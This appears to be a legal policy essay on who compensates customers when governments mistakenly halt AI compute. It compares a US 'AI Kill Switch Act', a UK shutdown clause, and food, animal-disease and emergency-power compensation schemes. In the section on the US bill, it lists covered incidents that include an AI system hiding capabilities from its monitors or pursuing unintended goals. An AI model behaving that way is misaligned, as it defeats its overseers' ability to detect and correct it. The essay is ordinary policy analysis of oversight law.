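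The enemy really was at Manila, though, and the Federal Circuit relied on a similar distinction in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), which concerned timber that the Forest Service had burned to slow a wildfire. The court let the owner's suit proceed and held that the government cannot avoid payment by invoking necessity unless there was an actual emergency. A customer would argue that a false alarm is not an actual emergency. The government could cite *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts should judge the need for a seizure on the facts as they appeared to the officer at the time. No court has had to decide which position applies to a reasonable mistake about an AI system. This is probably the most open question in the area, and it matters only to customers who permanently lost data or a model.

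Customers have even less chance of recovering money if the agency only asked the provider to suspend them. Tomato growers also brought a takings claim over the 2008 warning, but the Federal Circuit rejected it in *DiMare Fresh v. United States* (2015) because the FDA had only given advice and nobody had ordered growers to stop selling or shops to stop buying. An agency could therefore avoid a takings claim by phoning a provider and describing a danger in alarming terms. The provider would probably comply, since its contract allows it to. If a new statute compensated customers only for suspensions under binding orders, agencies would have a reason to make more of these calls.

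A legislature can provide compensation that the Constitution doesn't require, as some older safety statutes do, but it can also leave the loss with the customer. Texas did this for power cuts in 2025 through Senate Bill 6, which requires new data centers and other sites that draw at least 75 megawatts to be able to cut their use when the grid operator is shedding load in an emergency. They get no payment for the interruption. The law separately provides for a service in which large users compete to be paid for reducing demand before an emergency.

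The Texas rule is easier to defend than an uncompensated halt order. It applies to new connections, so a data center's owner knows about it before building and can buy generators or charge tenants less. The shortage is also measurable, and many users share the burden, whereas a halt order may single out one company based on a report that turns out to be wrong. Under either, the data center's tenants have only the contracts described above to rely on.

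### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to Perez, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, with one cosponsor, and the bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It has not become law.

The House bill applies to large AI businesses. It defines a "covered entity" as one that offers an AI system to others, earns at least $500 million a year from it, and has a system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in economic damage. They also include incidents that may not have hurt anyone, such as an AI system hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

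Mistakes are more likely with incidents of the second kind, because whether a system "concealed" something can depend on how engineers interpret its logs, while ten deaths are fairly easy to confirm. A compensation clause attached to this bill would have to cover cases where the secretary determined that an incident had occurred but later analysis showed that it had not.

A company that only rents out machines probably falls outside the definition, so the Friday-night order to the data center's owner would need another legal basis. But the bill could still reach the X-ray company if its agent used a large developer's model. The secretary could order the developer to suspend access for a particular account or user that the secretary has identified as a risk. The government could therefore name the X-ray company and have the developer cut it off.

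The covered entity, but not the X-ray company, would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The covered entity could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but filing the petition would not pause the order.

The developer has little reason to fight on a small customer's behalf. Violating the emergency provisions could cost it up to $20 million a day, more than nearly any single account is worth, while obeying costs it one customer's fees.

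The notice customers would receive could help them prove when a loss began. The bill would also require the developer to preserve the model and its telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did), which could later show that the alarm was false. But customers might not see this evidence, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that a developer submits to the secretary from freedom-of-information requests. The secretary would have to report to Congress on each order and the determination behind it, but the bill does not require publication. A customer seeking compensation under another law would need a court order to obtain the records.

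The bill provides no compensation for customers. It also doesn't shield the developer from their claims, so in theory they could still sue under their contracts, subject to the exclusions and caps on liability in those contracts.

The bill might help customers more by limiting how much of a service is halted. When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a developer could slow a system down, switch off one capability or move users to an earlier version before shutting everything off. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Hospitals that kept an older X-ray model over the weekend would have much less to claim for. But the secretary would have to consider these options, not adopt them, and Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service.

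### The British "last-resort" clause

The British proposal does mention compensation. It began as New Clause 12, an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill led by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with eleven cosponsors from several parties. According to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the clause would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk.

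The clause would let the High Court make any order it thinks fit, "including" one for compensation. This remedy does not apply to the shutdown direction, so it is much narrower than a government indemnity for mistaken halts.

The clause contains two powers to turn systems off. One is the direction itself, and the other is a power to enforce regulations that would require data centers to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and run regular drills, among other things. If the minister reasonably believes that someone has broken these regulations, is breaking them or may be about to, officials could close the premises or turn systems off themselves. After using this enforcement power, but not after giving a direction, the minister must give written reasons and tell the "operator or provider" of its right to go to the High Court.

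Suppose two data centers each have an innocent customer. The first obeys a shutdown direction within minutes, and the danger turns out not to have existed. The clause gives this data center no route to compensation. The second has skipped its drills, so officials enter and turn off its systems. It can apply to the High Court, although the court may not be very sympathetic. This difference is presumably an accident of drafting. A remedy against officials who enter a building and turn off its systems is a normal safeguard, and the drafters may not have considered a mistaken direction that everyone obeyed.

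Customers of the data center would have trouble applying in either case. The Commons version defined a data center operator but not a "provider," and a customer that rents machines is not clearly either one. The clause also doesn't specify which losses count, or whether the applicant must show that the minister acted unreasonably. A court with power to make any order it thinks fit could compensate the data center for customers' losses that it is liable for, or could award nothing.

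The clause could also prolong a mistaken halt, because it would require the data center to report the incident and put measures in place to prevent a recurrence before resuming operations. This requirement makes sense after a real emergency, but after a false alarm there is nothing to prevent, and customers would wait while the data center worked out how to comply. The regulations could make an exception for false alarms, but the clause does not require one.

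The bill left the Commons without the clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes on amendments in the debate of June 16, including one that defeated a proposed strategy on foreign technology by 255 to 77. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version of the clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 21.

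The Lords version would cover some customers by adding the term "AI provider," which means anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. A system meets that test if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The X-ray company sells to hospitals, so it would probably qualify. A company of the same size that was still training its first model would not qualify, because it has no users, even though its lost training run might cost more than the X-ray company's loss.

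AI providers that qualified would have to maintain their own shutdown equipment, run drills and follow the same steps before resuming. Failing to comply would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A small company might reasonably prefer to give up the remedy to avoid these duties.

The revised clause also has a numbering mistake, because the drafters inserted a new subsection on criminal penalties without updating the references that followed it. The duty to notify people of their right to go to court now refers to the subsection on penalties, and the High Court's power refers to a list of enforcement measures instead of to an application. British judges can correct an obvious slip, and the earlier version makes the intended meaning clear. But even with the numbers corrected, the remedy would cover only the enforcement power.

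*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported on September 7 that peers were still calling on the government to introduce emergency shutdown powers. The government instead tabled an amendment on October 19 that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says a government clause from the same week would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products.

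The last-resort clause does not appear to have become law by early December. The Lords defeated the government twice in October, but those votes concerned regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). The clause would probably have needed government support to get into the bill, and there is no sign that it had any. By November 24 the bill was back in the Commons, where members were voting on the Lords' changes (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*, 2026).

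### Perez's proposal for orders to infrastructure firms

Both bills mostly concern the companies that run AI systems or the buildings that house them. Perez's emergency orders to compute providers are closer to the Friday-night case, and they could also go to the services that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to outside tools. Because an agency could act on a forecast of harm, before any incident, more of these halts would probably be mistakes.

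The expiry date on each order would reduce the harm from a mistaken suspension, because a halt could not continue just because officials forgot about it after the emergency. Each order would also name who can certify that the conditions for resuming have been met. Railway's experience suggests that these measures would help only partly, since most of its outage came after Google had restored the account.

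Perez would also require providers to authenticate every stop command and check that the sender has the authority to give it. Otherwise, an impostor could shut down a company by pretending to be the agency. All three ways of compensating customers would work poorly in this case. No government measure would have caused the loss, the impostor would not have posted a bond, and a right to damages is worth little against someone the customer can't find. A drafter could make the provider pay if it failed to check the command, which would give it a good reason to check.

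Perez leaves out compensation, but says that among the questions a law of stopping must settle is who is responsible when someone wrongfully activates a stop. The reforms aim to prevent harm and prepare for it. One would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service when their AI systems stop. A hospital, for example, might need to keep enough radiologists on call to read urgent X-rays without AI. Patients would be safer during a halt, whether or not it was a mistake. But the hospital would pay for that cover every weekend, and the X-ray company would still have no one to claim compensation from.

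## Statutes under which government pays for mistaken safety orders

A legislature can give the X-ray company a claim that it lacks under its contract and the Constitution. Several legislatures have created similar claims in other fields. British councils compensate traders whose suspect goods turn out to meet the rules, German authorities compensate people who appeared dangerous but were not, and Canada promises compensation for losses caused by its emergency powers. American statutes are harder to adapt because most pay for property that the government uses or destroys, not for activity that it stops by mistake.

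### Suspected goods that broke no rule

Under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, as it stood in December 2017, a council in England can ban the sale of a shipment of toys for up to six months if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the toys break a safety rule. If the toys turn out to comply, the council must pay for any loss or damage the ban caused, even if it had good reasons for its suspicion and the ban was therefore lawful.

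Claimants lose this right if the ban was due to their own "neglect or default." An importer who gave the officer grounds for suspicion by losing the test certificates might get nothing. A shop that stocked the same toys could still claim, because the exclusion concerns only each claimant's own conduct. That is a fair way to treat a chain of businesses, but the exclusion is all or nothing. Under a similar clause, the X-ray company could lose its whole claim over a minor lapse, such as forgetting to warn its provider about a new backup schedule.

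The right belongs to "any person having an interest in the goods," whether or not that person received the notice. A drafter adapting this phrase to computing would have to decide whether the interest must be in the workload or in the computers. The X-ray company owns its program and data but rents the machines, so it could claim if an interest in the workload were enough. If the interest had to be in the computers, the provider could claim and the company might not.

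The test for payment, whether the goods broke a safety rule, would be harder to adapt. It works for toys because a laboratory can test them against detailed standards. Few comparable standards exist for AI workloads, so nearly every suspended customer could show that it had broken none, including one whose agent was out of control. A compute statute would therefore have to define what counts as dangerous.

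### Three days to get to court

Under section 12 of the *Food Safety Act 1990*, an officer who is satisfied that a food business poses an imminent risk to health can close it at once by serving a notice on the proprietor. The notice lapses after three days unless the officer has applied to a court to confirm it. The enforcement authority must compensate the proprietor for any loss from complying, unless the officer applied in time and the court finds that the risk existed when the officer served the notice.

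The deadline requires the authority to justify its order in court. A toy importer has to show that the toys complied, but a closed restaurant can wait for the authority to prove its case. The officer must gather the evidence, give the proprietor at least a day's notice of the application, and persuade a court that had no part in the decision. If the evidence looks weak, the authority has a reason to concede early, because the compensation it would owe grows with each day the restaurant stays shut. But it may also be tempted to fight a bad case, since conceding means certain payment and the court might still rule in its favor.

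The court decides whether there was a risk, so a restaurant with rats in its kitchen gets no payment even if no customer fell ill.

If the same rule had applied to the X-ray company, the agency would have had to warn the company on Saturday and apply to the court by the end of Sunday, because the order was served on Friday night and the three days include the day of service. Engineers did not find the backups until Monday. The agency might have found the mistake sooner if it had studied the logs over the weekend to prepare its application. If it had applied anyway, the court would have rejected the application because of the engineers' findings. However, the deadline applies only to the application. The notice stays in force until the court decides, so a long wait could harm the customer even if the court does not confirm the halt. The court could take much longer to decide a case about AI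 logs than one about a dirty kitchen.

The solicitor Gallagher says officers follow the same timetable for hygiene emergency prohibition notices, which close restaurants and other caterers under separate regulations. Neither the 1987 act nor section 12 requires authorities to publish what they pay, and no national totals are known. Arbitrators settle disputes under both, so there are few court judgments.

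Section 12 compensates only the proprietor. If a compute statute copied it and the agency addressed its order to the data center's owner, the owner could claim its lost fees, but the X-ray company could claim nothing.

Other powers in the same act provide less compensation or none. An officer can detain suspect food for up to 21 days while deciding whether it is safe. If it is, section 9 entitles the owner to compensation for the food's fall in value, but not for other losses such as missed sales. Section 13 lets a minister ban trade in a food across the country and provides no compensation.

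In 1998 the health secretary used section 13 against a Somerset farm's cheese after a boy became seriously ill with *E. coli*. Eastside Cheese, which had bought some of the cheese to mature and resell, argued that officials should have used section 9, which would have compensated owners of safe cheese. The High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the government in 1999. Ministers had good reasons to want one national order instead of dozens of local ones. Still, the case shows that a right to compensation gives little protection if the government can achieve the same result through a power that does not require compensation.

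### Apparent danger in German law

German courts judge whether a safety order was lawful by what the authorities could know at the time, but they use hindsight to decide compensation. For example, police might hear screams from an apartment, break down the door and find an empty room with a horror film playing. Lawyers call this an "apparent danger" (*Anscheinsgefahr*), meaning that a reasonable officer would have seen a danger although there was none. The entry would be lawful, but the Federal Court of Justice held in 1992 that people in the resident's position can claim compensation as if they had been uninvolved bystanders, unless they were responsible for the circumstances that made the danger seem real, for instance by staging the screams as a prank.

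This suits the Friday-night halt well, because a court can compensate the X-ray company without criticizing the agency. But a drafter would have to word the exclusion carefully. An alarm about an AI system will usually come from something the system did, so a clause that excluded every customer whose workload caused the appearance of danger would exclude almost everyone. The X-ray company's agent did copy large files to unfamiliar servers, but making backups is ordinary, and the company should lose its claim only if it was careless in how it made them.

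German state laws set the details. North Rhine-Westphalia's law on public-order authorities also compensates people for unlawful measures, even if no official was at fault. A claimant doesn't have to prove whether a mistake was reasonable, because compensation is due either way. The law covers ordinary lost earnings, but it covers further lost profits only where refusing them would cause undue hardship. A young AI company therefore probably couldn't recover the profits it expected from a product launch. If the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the loss, the civil courts can reduce the payment instead of refusing it.

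German courts have been reluctant to extend these rules to measures that affect whole industries. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice rejected an innkeeper's claim over a pandemic closure and left compensation on that scale to the legislature. The danger in that case was real, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the government must pay after a false alarm. But an order suspending service to every customer of a popular AI model would raise the same worry about the cost of compensation.

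### Canada's promise and the frozen bank accounts

On paper, Canada's Emergencies Act is more generous than either. Section 48 requires a minister to award "reasonable compensation to any person who suffers loss, injury or damage" from measures taken under the act. The claimant does not have to show that the emergency was a false alarm. The section also covers measures "purported" to be taken under the act, so people should still be able to claim compensation after a ruling that officials had no power to take those measures.

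The government can narrow this promise by regulation. It can decide who is eligible, cap payments, rank groups of claimants or pay everyone a share of what they lost. Claimants must give up any right to sue the government over the same events. Anyone unhappy with the minister's decision has three months to appeal to a Federal Court judge, who can award more than the cap allows. The money comes from the national treasury.

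The government first used the act in February 2022, to end trucker protests in Ottawa and at border crossings. The Government of Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks to stop serving anyone involved in the banned protests and left them to work out which customers those were. It shielded the banks from civil suits for complying. The banks froze about C$7.8 million in just over 200 accounts, according to Air Freight News' *Banks freeze millions in truck convoy funds under Trudeau edict*. They were much like a compute provider carrying out a halt order, since they held something their customers needed and had little to lose by withholding it.

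No one whose account was frozen is known to have received an award under section 48. In April 2022 a member of Parliament asked in writing whether the government had set up a compensation program for accounts frozen in error (openparliament.ca, 2022), and no such program is known. A finance official advised people in this position to contact their bank and then, if necessary, the police, according to another record on openparliament.ca. The official had not heard of any mistaken freezes. There may have been very few, and because the order lasted only about eight days, many losses may have been too small to pursue. But a right to compensation is also hard to use if officials send people to their bank without mentioning it.

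In May 2022 an assistant deputy minister of finance told a parliamentary committee that the government had not frozen any accounts and that the banks had been responsible for such measures (openparliament.ca). This would be a weak defense to a claim under section 48, because the banks were acting under the government's order. An AI agency could still make the same argument about a compute provider that had to decide which workloads an order covered. A statute could prevent this by treating anything a provider does in good faith to carry out an order as the agency's own act.

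In response to the truckers' protests, the Government of Canada's *Emergency Measures Regulations* (2022) also let officials demand help with towing vehicles and set the payment in advance at the local market rate. People who only suffered a loss had to apply for compensation under the act.

The courts have spent years considering whether the government should have used the Emergencies Act. A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026) found the decision to use the act unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority. The government calls this "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight," according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Bronskill (2026) reported in October, in *Supreme Court of Canada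 to hear federal appeal*, that the Supreme Court will hear the government's appeal. True North described a separate suit in which 19 people and a company each sought C$2.2 million from the government, police, banks and others. No judgment in that suit is known.

Section 48 could have spared claimants this wait, because under it they can be paid whichever side is right. This is a strong reason to decide compensation separately from whether officials behaved properly.

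Australia has a more precise rule for mistakes by intermediaries such as banks. When a bank wrongly freezes assets under United Nations sanctions, section 25 of the Charter of the United Nations Act 1945 can require the national government to compensate the owner. The law firm guide *Wrongly frozen assets* explains that this applies only if the owner told the bank to use or release the asset and the bank refused in good faith and without negligence. If the bank was negligent, the owner has to pursue the bank instead.

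A rule like Australia's would help customers whose provider stops more than an order requires, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Americans too. Those customers could argue that the company acted in good faith to comply, without having to prove that the government intended the result.

### American payments for using or destroying property

Section 606 of the Communications Act, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 47*, lets the president close radio stations or put them under government control in a national emergency. During a war or threat of war, the president can do the same to wire communications. The government owes the owners "just compensation," but only for "use or control," so an owner whose station the government closes and leaves empty may get nothing. A halted AI workload is much more like that closed station than one the government is using.

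The payment procedure is more useful. The president works out what is due and asks Congress for the money. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest. Suppose the president offers $1 million and the owner refuses. The owner gets $750,000 and sues. If the court puts the loss at $1.4 million, the government owes another $650,000. If the court puts it at $900,000, the government owes another $150,000, and the owner ends up with $100,000 less than the original offer. This discourages weak lawsuits but still gives owners most of the offered money while they sue.

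But an official can make a low first offer, and 75% of a low offer may not keep a small company in business. Congress also has to approve the money before anyone receives it. According to the text on CustomsMobile, the Atomic Energy Act uses the same 75% formula for property the government acquires under it, but the agency pays most such claims itself.

One of two relevant rules in the Federal Power Act lets the government take over a licensed hydroelectric project when national safety demands it. Under the version published by GPO (2015), the government must pay fair compensation for using the property, based on a reasonable peacetime profit plus the cost of restoring the site. Setting compensation for computing in a similar way would stop a provider from charging emergency prices for machines that an agency commandeered.

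The other rule, section 202(c), lets the Department of Energy order power companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency. If the companies involved cannot agree on terms, federal regulators can decide who pays whom. In May 2025 the department ordered J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant that was about to close, to stay open. Its owner reported net costs of about $80 million through September, and regulators let it recover them from electricity users across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was any emergency, but the owner's right to recover its costs did not depend on whether there was one. The plant supplied electricity, so the people who supposedly benefited could be charged for it. A halted workload produces nothing that anyone can be charged for, so a scheme to compensate computing customers would need another source of money.

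**Animal-disease payments** are a closer parallel to compensation for a halt order because the government destroys property as a precaution. Under the Animal Health Protection Act, the Department of Agriculture compensates farmers for animals it orders killed, whether or not each one was infected. It pays their market value, less any compensation from other sources, and courts cannot review the amount. Farmers who broke the disease-control rules can lose the payment. For bird flu, the department pays for birds that are alive when it acts but not those already dead, which rewards farmers for reporting an outbreak early. It does not pay for the months a barn stands empty.

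The department has made more than $1 billion of these payments to poultry farmers since the current bird flu outbreak began in 2022. Some farms were infected repeatedly and were paid each time. Since the end of 2024, a large commercial farm that has had the disease has had to pass a hygiene and security audit before restocking to be eligible for another payment. Some farms near an outbreak must also pass one.

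An AI statute could similarly reserve full compensation for customers that had saved their work regularly, kept usable logs and given their provider an emergency contact. These steps would reduce losses and make mistakes easier to discover. The conditions would have to be cheap to meet, however, or the small companies that most need compensation would be the least likely to qualify.

The department's bird flu rules also show how a payment can be divided. Large poultry companies often own the birds, while contract farmers own the barns and do the work. The department used to pay the birds' owners and leave the farmers to rely on their contracts, but since 2016 it has split the payment between owners and farmers. Ownership is similarly split in AI computing, where the provider owns the machines and the customer owns the work running on them.

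### Whether the bill makes officials hesitate

If an agency has to pay for mistaken halts, its officials may wait too long to order a halt. This risk is greatest when a single order could stop a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. How much officials hesitate may depend on who pays, which differs greatly between statutes.

| Scheme | Does payment depend on a mistake? | Who pays | Who settles disputes |
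|---|---|---|---|
| UK suspected goods | Yes | The authority that gave the notice | Arbitrator |
| UK food closures | Yes, or on a missed deadline | The authority that gave the notice | Arbitrator |
| German apparent danger | Yes | State or local government | Civil courts |
| Canadian emergency powers | No | National treasury | Minister, then a Federal Court judge |
| US communications takeovers | No | Federal government, once Congress approves | Federal courts |
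| US emergency power orders | No | Other power companies and their customers | Federal energy regulators |
| US animal disease | No | Federal government | Department of Agriculture |

American pesticide law provides some evidence for the objection. From 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency had to compensate owners of pesticides that it suspended as an imminent hazard and then banned. By the 1980s compensation for a few products threatened to use up much of the agency's pesticide budget, and critics told Congress that this discouraged it from suspending others. Congress changed the rule in 1988. Manufacturers can now collect only if Congress has set aside money for them in advance, while farmers and other users are paid from a permanent federal fund for court judgments. The critics may well have been right, but nobody can know how many suspensions the agency would have ordered if it had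 not had to pay compensation.

Officials can also avoid liability by having an owner deal with a danger voluntarily. British food officers often accept an owner's offer to close, and official guidance warns that an owner who closes voluntarily gives up any right to compensation. Voluntary closures have outnumbered emergency notices in the Food Standards Agency's annual figures. A voluntary closure is also quicker and less embarrassing for the restaurant, so the figures don't prove that officers are protecting their budgets. But an AI agency that had to pay for mistaken orders, and not for requests, could avoid liability in the same way by requesting a suspension instead of ordering it.

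The cost of compensation, however, has not visibly stopped officials from ordering culls for bird flu. Farmers have lost more than 150 million birds since 2022, many of them to government-ordered culls, and payment may even have helped officials by encouraging farmers to report outbreaks. Canada's ministers likewise used the Emergencies Act in 2022 even though it provides compensation for anyone who lost money. Neither example is decisive, because both governments pay from national funds and owe compensation for correct decisions as well as mistaken ones. A veterinarian who orders an unnecessary cull therefore costs the department no more than one who orders a necessary cull of the same size. The British and German rules, by contrast, require compensation only for mistaken orders.

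There is too little evidence to show how strongly liability affects an official facing an emergency, but the pesticide case suggests that compensation should not come from the agency's own budget. A national fund could pay customers, and the agency could publish every payment with an explanation of what went wrong. Officials would still have a reason to be careful, but they would not have to choose between stopping a dangerous system and paying their staff. They should also be immune from personal liability for honest mistakes, as they are in Canada.

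### Drafting choices for compute halts

A statute could follow German law in distinguishing lawful orders from mistaken ones, and require the government to pay if the danger did not exist, even if the order seemed sensible at the time. It could also adopt the British deadline, under which the agency would have to lift the halt after three days or ask a court to confirm it, so that a customer would not need to sue an agency that held all the evidence. Judges would probably need technical advisers and a way to hear secret intelligence. The halt should expire if the court takes too long, because a customer with a good case could otherwise go bankrupt while waiting.

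The deadline would be less useful for very short halts. An agency that restored service after eight hours would have no reason to apply to a court, so under the food rule it would automatically owe compensation, even if the danger had been real and the customer had fixed it that afternoon. That may be too generous to careless customers. The drafter could let the agency seek a finding after the halt ends, or deny payment to a customer responsible for a real danger.

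When a customer is at fault, reducing its payment seems better than refusing it. The X-ray company might lose a tenth of its award for failing to announce its backups, but a customer that ignored repeated warnings about its agent might lose the whole award. A tribunal would need some discretion to distinguish such cases, which would make awards slower and less predictable.

The fund could pay in stages. It could quickly refund fees for the suspended hours, which invoices and logs can prove, and then pay 75% of its estimate for other losses while the parties argued over the rest. If the tribunal later found that the danger was real, the customer would have to repay the money, and some could not. A smaller advance would reduce that risk but help fewer companies survive.

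The scheme should cover agency requests as well as orders, and the same limits should apply to other emergency powers that can cause the same halt. Otherwise officials will have a reason to use whichever route doesn't require compensation. Taxpayers have less reason to pay for losses when the request comes from a private security firm, because the government may not have known about it.

**Who may claim** matters more for computing than for food. A restaurant's owner usually suffers most of the loss when it closes, so paying the owner makes sense. When an agency halts a rented workload, the provider loses some fees, or none if its contract lets it keep charging, but its customer may lose a business. A statute that paid only the recipient of the order would therefore not cover the main loss. The law should name suspended customers as claimants in their own right and let providers recover their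 costs separately.

Including downstream users would be much more expensive. The hospitals that relied on the X-ray company and the patients who had to wait did nothing wrong. But a halt of a widely used model could affect millions of people, and a fund that tried to assess all their claims might pay nobody for years. Canada's act lets the government rank claimants and scale down payments. If a fund with $10 million received $40 million of valid claims, it could pay everyone a quarter of their loss or pay suspended customers first.

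A simpler rule would allow claims only from providers and suspended customers, but a customer's claim could include whatever it owed its users under contracts signed before the halt. The hospitals would then seek payment from the X-ray company, which could claim that amount from the fund. A hospital that had not negotiated for compensation would bear its own loss.

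## What governments paid after emergency safety warnings

British, German and Canadian law provides for payment after some safety measures, but few public records show who collected it. Records are better for three episodes in which officials warned against a product or banned it: American cranberries in 1959, children's sleepwear in 1977 and Spanish cucumbers in 2011. Each time, politicians arranged payment after the losses.

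These three cases can't show how often governments pay. They are well known partly because somebody eventually offered money, while growers who lost a harvest and gave up would have left few records. The losses were also easier to price than those from a halted AI workload, since cranberries have a market price and pajamas have a production cost, but nobody buys and sells half-finished training runs.

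### Cranberries before Thanksgiving

On November 9, 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the Food and Drug Administration announced that its chemists had found the weed killer aminotriazole in that year's cranberries. The FDA's history of the episode calls the chemical a recognized carcinogen. The first contaminated berries came from the Pacific Northwest, but officials soon implicated other states. By mid-November, sales were down from a year earlier by 63% for fresh cranberries and 73% for canned ones, according to Little in History.com.

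The warning had a real basis. The New England Historical Society says that the Department of Agriculture had approved aminotriazole only for use after the harvest, and that the FDA had seized three million pounds of contaminated Oregon cranberries in 1957. But FDA chemists tested batches of the 1959 crop and eventually cleared 99% of the berries, according to *Cranberry scare of 1959*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

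Within a year of the warning, TIME's *Cranberries Redeemed* reported that two-thirds of the cranberry crop remained unsold and that the government had just promised $10 million for unsold, uncontaminated stocks. The government seems to have paid somewhat less, over $8 million according to Little and about $8.5 million according to Alabama Public Radio. The Wikipedia article puts the total loss at more than $40 million. If that is right, growers recovered about a fifth of it.

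Growers got no compensation for contaminated berries. Growers who had already sold clean berries at a steep discount would apparently have got none either, because the offer covered only unsold stocks. Ocean Spray, the growers' cooperative, laid off a third of its staff, and payments for fruit would not have replaced their wages.

The offshore drilling moratorium of 2010 raised the question of what to do for businesses caught by a measure that was justified for others but not for them. After the cranberry scare, the government paid growers whose berries were clean, even though the warning was right about other growers' fruit. An AI statute could treat customers the same way after an agency halted everyone who used a certain model. Engineers would examine each workload, and the customers they cleared could claim compensation. This would be slower than testing fruit, because a chemist can check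 a batch of berries for one weed killer, while engineers might disagree for weeks about whether an AI agent was safe.

### The wrong strain on Spanish cucumbers

In May and June 2011, an *E. coli* outbreak killed 50 people in Germany and one each in Sweden and the United States. In Germany, 4,321 people fell ill, and 852 of them developed a complication that can lead to kidney failure, according to Claims Journal's *Germany* (2011).

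While investigators were still looking for the source of the outbreak, Hamburg's health minister, Cornelia Prüfer-Storcks, told a press conference that scientists had found dangerous *E. coli* in samples of Spanish cucumbers. Later tests showed that this was not the strain making people ill (FreshPlaza, *City of Hamburg sentenced to pay damages*). In early June investigators traced the outbreak to a sprout farm near Hamburg, which had probably used contaminated fenugreek seeds from Egypt.

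The announcement had already prompted an alert across the European Union, and cucumber sales had slumped in every member country. Spanish growers may have lost as much as $200 million a week, according to Food Safety News' *German court Spanish cucumber grower should be compensated for being wrongly accused* (2015).

The cucumbers did carry a harmful type of *E. coli*, though not the one Hamburg was looking for. If a statute paid only when there was "no danger," the government could therefore refuse to pay the growers. It could also refuse to pay the X-ray company if engineers found that its agent was only making backups but also discovered an unrelated security flaw. A better test would be whether the danger the agency cited existed.

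European relief money came fairly quickly. By December the EU had provided €227 million to producers who had withdrawn cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce, courgettes and sweet peppers from the market, according to The Local's *Spanish sue Hamburg for E.coli cucumber warning* (2011). Growers did not have to show that anyone in Hamburg had been careless. But producers all over Europe shared the money, and the total, worth roughly $320 million in mid-2011, was less than two weeks of Spain's losses at the highest estimate.

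Growers of other vegetables had lost sales too. Some who produced rocket, among other crops, sued the German government over its federal agencies' advice on tomatoes, cucumbers and leaf lettuce. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) says they accused the agencies of breaching their official duties. The case therefore depended on how officials had acted, and it didn't matter that the tomatoes had turned out to be safe. The growers lost. Gleiss Lutz, the law firm that defended the government, reports in *2011 EHEC crisis* that the appeal court found that officials had a duty to inform the public and had weighed the risk to health against the harm to farming. The court also considered how uncertain the evidence was at the time. The growers then withdrew their appeals. Rocket was not one of the five vegetables on The Local's list, so losses on it may have gone uncompensated.

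**Frunet**, an organic cooperative in Málaga whose cucumbers officials had blamed by name, did better but waited much longer. It sued Hamburg for about €2.3 million in late November 2011. In 2015 a court ruled that the city must pay damages but left the amount for a second stage of the case, and Prüfer-Storcks announced an appeal. HortiDaily's *Germany to pay compensation for 2011 EHEC crisis* reports that Hamburg settled with Frunet and another Spanish company a little over six years after the outbreak.

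Each company got a sum in the middle six figures, but the city did not give the exact amount. If Frunet received €500,000, that was just over a fifth of its claim. Frunet also had to pay most of the costs of the main proceedings.

Frunet probably had a stronger case than the rocket growers because Hamburg had accused particular suppliers before scientists had finished identifying the strain, while the federal agencies had only given advice about kinds of vegetable. A halted AI customer is more like Frunet, since a halt order usually identifies whose workload must stop. But the settlement left no final ruling that a later claimant could rely on.

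Frunet's sales director told Food Safety News that the company wanted its reputation restored as well as money. The X-ray company might feel the same if hospitals remembered it as the firm whose AI the government had shut down. A statute could require the agency to publish a correction and send it to everyone it had warned. This would cost little and might keep the company from losing a contract.

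### Pajamas that met one rule and broke another

The American ban on Tris, a flame retardant, responded to a real hazard. Clothing companies used Tris to meet federal fire-safety standards for children's sleepwear, which the government introduced in 1971 and extended to larger sizes in 1974. In February 1977 the National Cancer Institute's preliminary results showed that Tris caused cancer in rats and mice, and on April 8 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's clothing treated with it. Businesses that had obeyed the fire rules were left with stock they could not sell, and they argued for years about who should pay for it.

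The companies that cut and sewed the pajamas bore most of the loss. Shops had to refund parents, and the clothing makers had to refund the shops, but the makers could not pass the cost back to the textile mills. The makers had not always known that the fabric contained Tris. One witness told Congress that the ban had caused at least three small manufacturers to close, according to hearing extracts in a folder at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

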